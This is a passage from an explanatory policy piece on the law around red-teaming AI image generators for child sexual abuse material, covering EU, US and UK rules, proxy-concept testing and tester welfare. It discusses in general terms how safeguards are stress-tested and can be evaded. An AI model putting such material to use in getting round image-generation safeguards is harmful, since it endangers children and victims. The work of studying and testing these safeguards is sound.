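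Under recital 13 of the EU regulation that banned AI systems for producing CSAM, the ban should not prevent anyone from offering or using a system where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The recital's examples include police investigations, and red-teaming to assess whether a system complies with the ban. The phrase "without right" comes from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which requires member states to punish certain acts when committed without right.

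The recital offers limited protection because it narrows only the AI Act's own ban and does not add a defence to any country's criminal code. In a member state with no defence for testers, a developer could avoid a fine under the Act and still be prosecuted for the images. An academic with a new unlearning method might not fit the recital's example, since she has no product to assess for compliance.

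Collecting the evidence a provider needs to show that its safeguards work may be a crime in the provider's own country. The provider could instead offer results from lawful substitute tests, and the regulator would have to decide whether those were good enough.

### The American position

The United States has no federal exemption for testers. Kale and colleagues summarise who may do what with this material, mainly from an American perspective:

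| | Public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access it | No | Only in rare cases | Yes | Yes |
| Use digital fingerprints of it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train software on it | No | Only in rare cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate it | No | No | No | Yes |

Even the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children can't legally test an image generator by producing abuse images. The police can, but Kale and colleagues note that police may lack the money or the technical expertise.

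Federal law has a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them. The defence doesn't cover producing them, and a serious test could easily produce more than two. *Anderegg* doesn't protect a company either, because it covers only what a person keeps at home.

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, with no exception for material from their own tests. A company whose staff generated a realistic image during testing might therefore have to report those employees and preserve the evidence for a year, which it could avoid by not testing at all.

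Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, cites an exception for adversarial testing in Arkansas's possession law, but that exception does not protect researchers from federal charges. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies agree not to sue good-faith researchers, though it acknowledged that this would protect them only from civil claims. It also recommended that governments consider protection for people who test for illegal content.

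Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, wants Congress to pass a narrow law protecting such tests. She told Mithani that the Justice Department could instead promise publicly not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022. A later administration could withdraw either that promise or an executive order to the same effect. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but doing so for a whole industry would be impractical. In January 2026, after the Grok scandal, she called for immediate congressional hearings on the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

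Two bills in the current Congress deal with related work, but neither would protect someone who checks what a finished model can generate. congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* describes a voluntary framework, with limited protection from liability, for finding and removing CSAM in training data. The other bill, which had passed the Senate by late May 2026, would protect cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement (BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*).

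### Testing with lawful substitutes

Developers who disclose their practice either use proxy concepts or avoid this testing, according to Kale and colleagues. A proxy is a lawful combination of concepts that stands in for the illegal one, such as the child wearing glasses in the study of data filtering.

Kale and colleagues trained small image models on pictures of faces that included people with blonde hair and people wearing glasses, but never a blonde person wearing glasses. The models produced the missing combination about 0.1 per cent of the time when the training set had 750 pictures of glasses, and 1.5 per cent of the time when it had 1,000. This increase fits the threshold that earlier research suggested.

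A second version, using black hair, was less encouraging. When the researchers generated pictures in a way meant to bring out the combination, it appeared about 9 per cent of the time with only 64 pictures of glasses and 27 per cent with 250. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the first version because the hair colours differ. Even so, a developer who measured only what a model tends to produce could badly underestimate what it can produce. The models were also tiny by current standards, and nobody knows how the threshold changes in larger ones.

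Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, suggests a simpler rule, which is to assume that any model able to depict both children and nude adults can combine them. A developer can test each ability separately without generating illegal content. The rule is sensible as a warning, but it doesn't help judge File E if the developer suppressed only the combination, because the model would still have both abilities.

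Researchers can also examine a model without generating pictures, as the Gaussian probing study did. This can suggest what an adapter was made for, but it does not measure how well a general-purpose model's safeguards work. It may also carry some legal risk, because a test that stops just before the decoder produces a viewable picture could leave data that is "capable of conversion" into an illegal image. No court appears to have considered this. Reading only an adapter's weights avoids the problem.

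The remaining option is to work through an organisation that may lawfully hold the material. Thorn's engineers do this. One of them, David Rust-Smith, told Mithani that waiting for partners' feedback slows development, and that Thorn would do more red-teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

### How far proxy results transfer

Mai and colleagues give two reasons why a proxy for illegal content might mislead researchers. A model may represent the illegal content differently from the proxy, and offenders may adapt models in ways that researchers did not simulate. Researchers could then overstate how well a safeguard works or miss how it fails.

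Whether a proxy is informative also depends on the safeguard. If a developer removed pictures of children from the training data, a test with a child in glasses is relevant, because the filtering should make every picture of a child harder to produce. If the developer suppressed only abuse imagery, the model should still draw a child in glasses, so the test reveals nothing about the safeguard. The researcher would have to suppress the glasses combination in a separate model and test that model. The result would be evidence about the suppression method, but a court or regulator usually needs evidence about a particular file.

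Testing a filter on harmless content probably gives better evidence that it fails than that it works. If people can easily get round the filter to produce a harmless combination, there is little reason to trust it against offenders. A filter that passes the test may still fail against offenders, who may try harder than the researchers did and have different standards for success. In the filtering study, human raters judged whether a picture showed a child in glasses and how old the child looked, but an offender might reject a picture that a rater accepted, or the reverse.

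Mai and colleagues propose that authorised organisations repeat proxy studies on real material once the British defence is available. Even a few such comparisons could show which proxies are reliable and reduce the need to generate illegal images in later tests.

### Protecting the people who test

Police officers, content moderators and data labellers have suffered serious psychological harm from viewing abuse material. The effect on red-teamers is much less well known, and Kale and colleagues list it as an open problem. Studies would need access to companies and their contractors, who may have little reason to take part.

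Review software can already offer some protection by blurring pictures, and automated systems can do part of the testing so that fewer people see the results. Automation can't yet replace human testers, because image models often fail in response to unusual requests that automated tests don't cover. Researchers who study the online communities involved also risk harassment and having their personal details published.

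Section 111 does not mention welfare, although ministers could make welfare protections a condition of authorisation. The UK government has promised an expert group to help design safeguards that protect researchers' wellbeing and prevent illegal material from leaking. Those safeguards should also protect victims. Testing an adapter trained on a known victim could create a new abuse image of that person, which is a strong reason to use a method that produces no images whenever one is adequate.

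### How wide the permission should be

Some child-protection bodies support wider testing. Kerry Smith, the Internet Watch Foundation's chief executive, welcomed the British plan and said that safety "needs to be baked into new technology by design". Pfefferkorn told Mithani that red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders ignore such limits.

Legal risk may also help explain why the public knows so little about existing tests. Kale and colleagues looked for public documentation of 14 well-known image and video generators. Five had none, and only the documents for OpenAI's two Sora models reported an evaluation for CSAM. Companies may have run tests that they did not report, but outsiders cannot check.

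One reason to keep permission narrow is that an offender might claim to be a researcher, and a broad good-faith defence would leave a jury to decide whether to believe him. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only a company's employees and contractors. Every additional laboratory also increases the chance of a leak and the number of people who see the material. A published paper that explains how a safeguard fails can also help people defeat it. In ordinary computer security, researchers warn the manufacturer privately and wait for a repair, but Mai and colleagues point out that a company selling nudification tools does not want to fix them.

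Another objection in American politics is that legal protection would reward large technology companies that deserve punishment. This is a weak reason to keep the tests illegal, because most of the people an untested model would harm are not its developers.

Requiring authorisation in advance, as Britain plans to, deals with impostors better than a general good-faith defence would. The police can check a list of authorised testers, and someone found with illegal images can't invent a research project afterwards. But Pfefferkorn's limit to employees and contractors would let companies choose who examines their products. Britain's scheme could avoid that by authorising some independent laboratories, provided universities can afford the fees.
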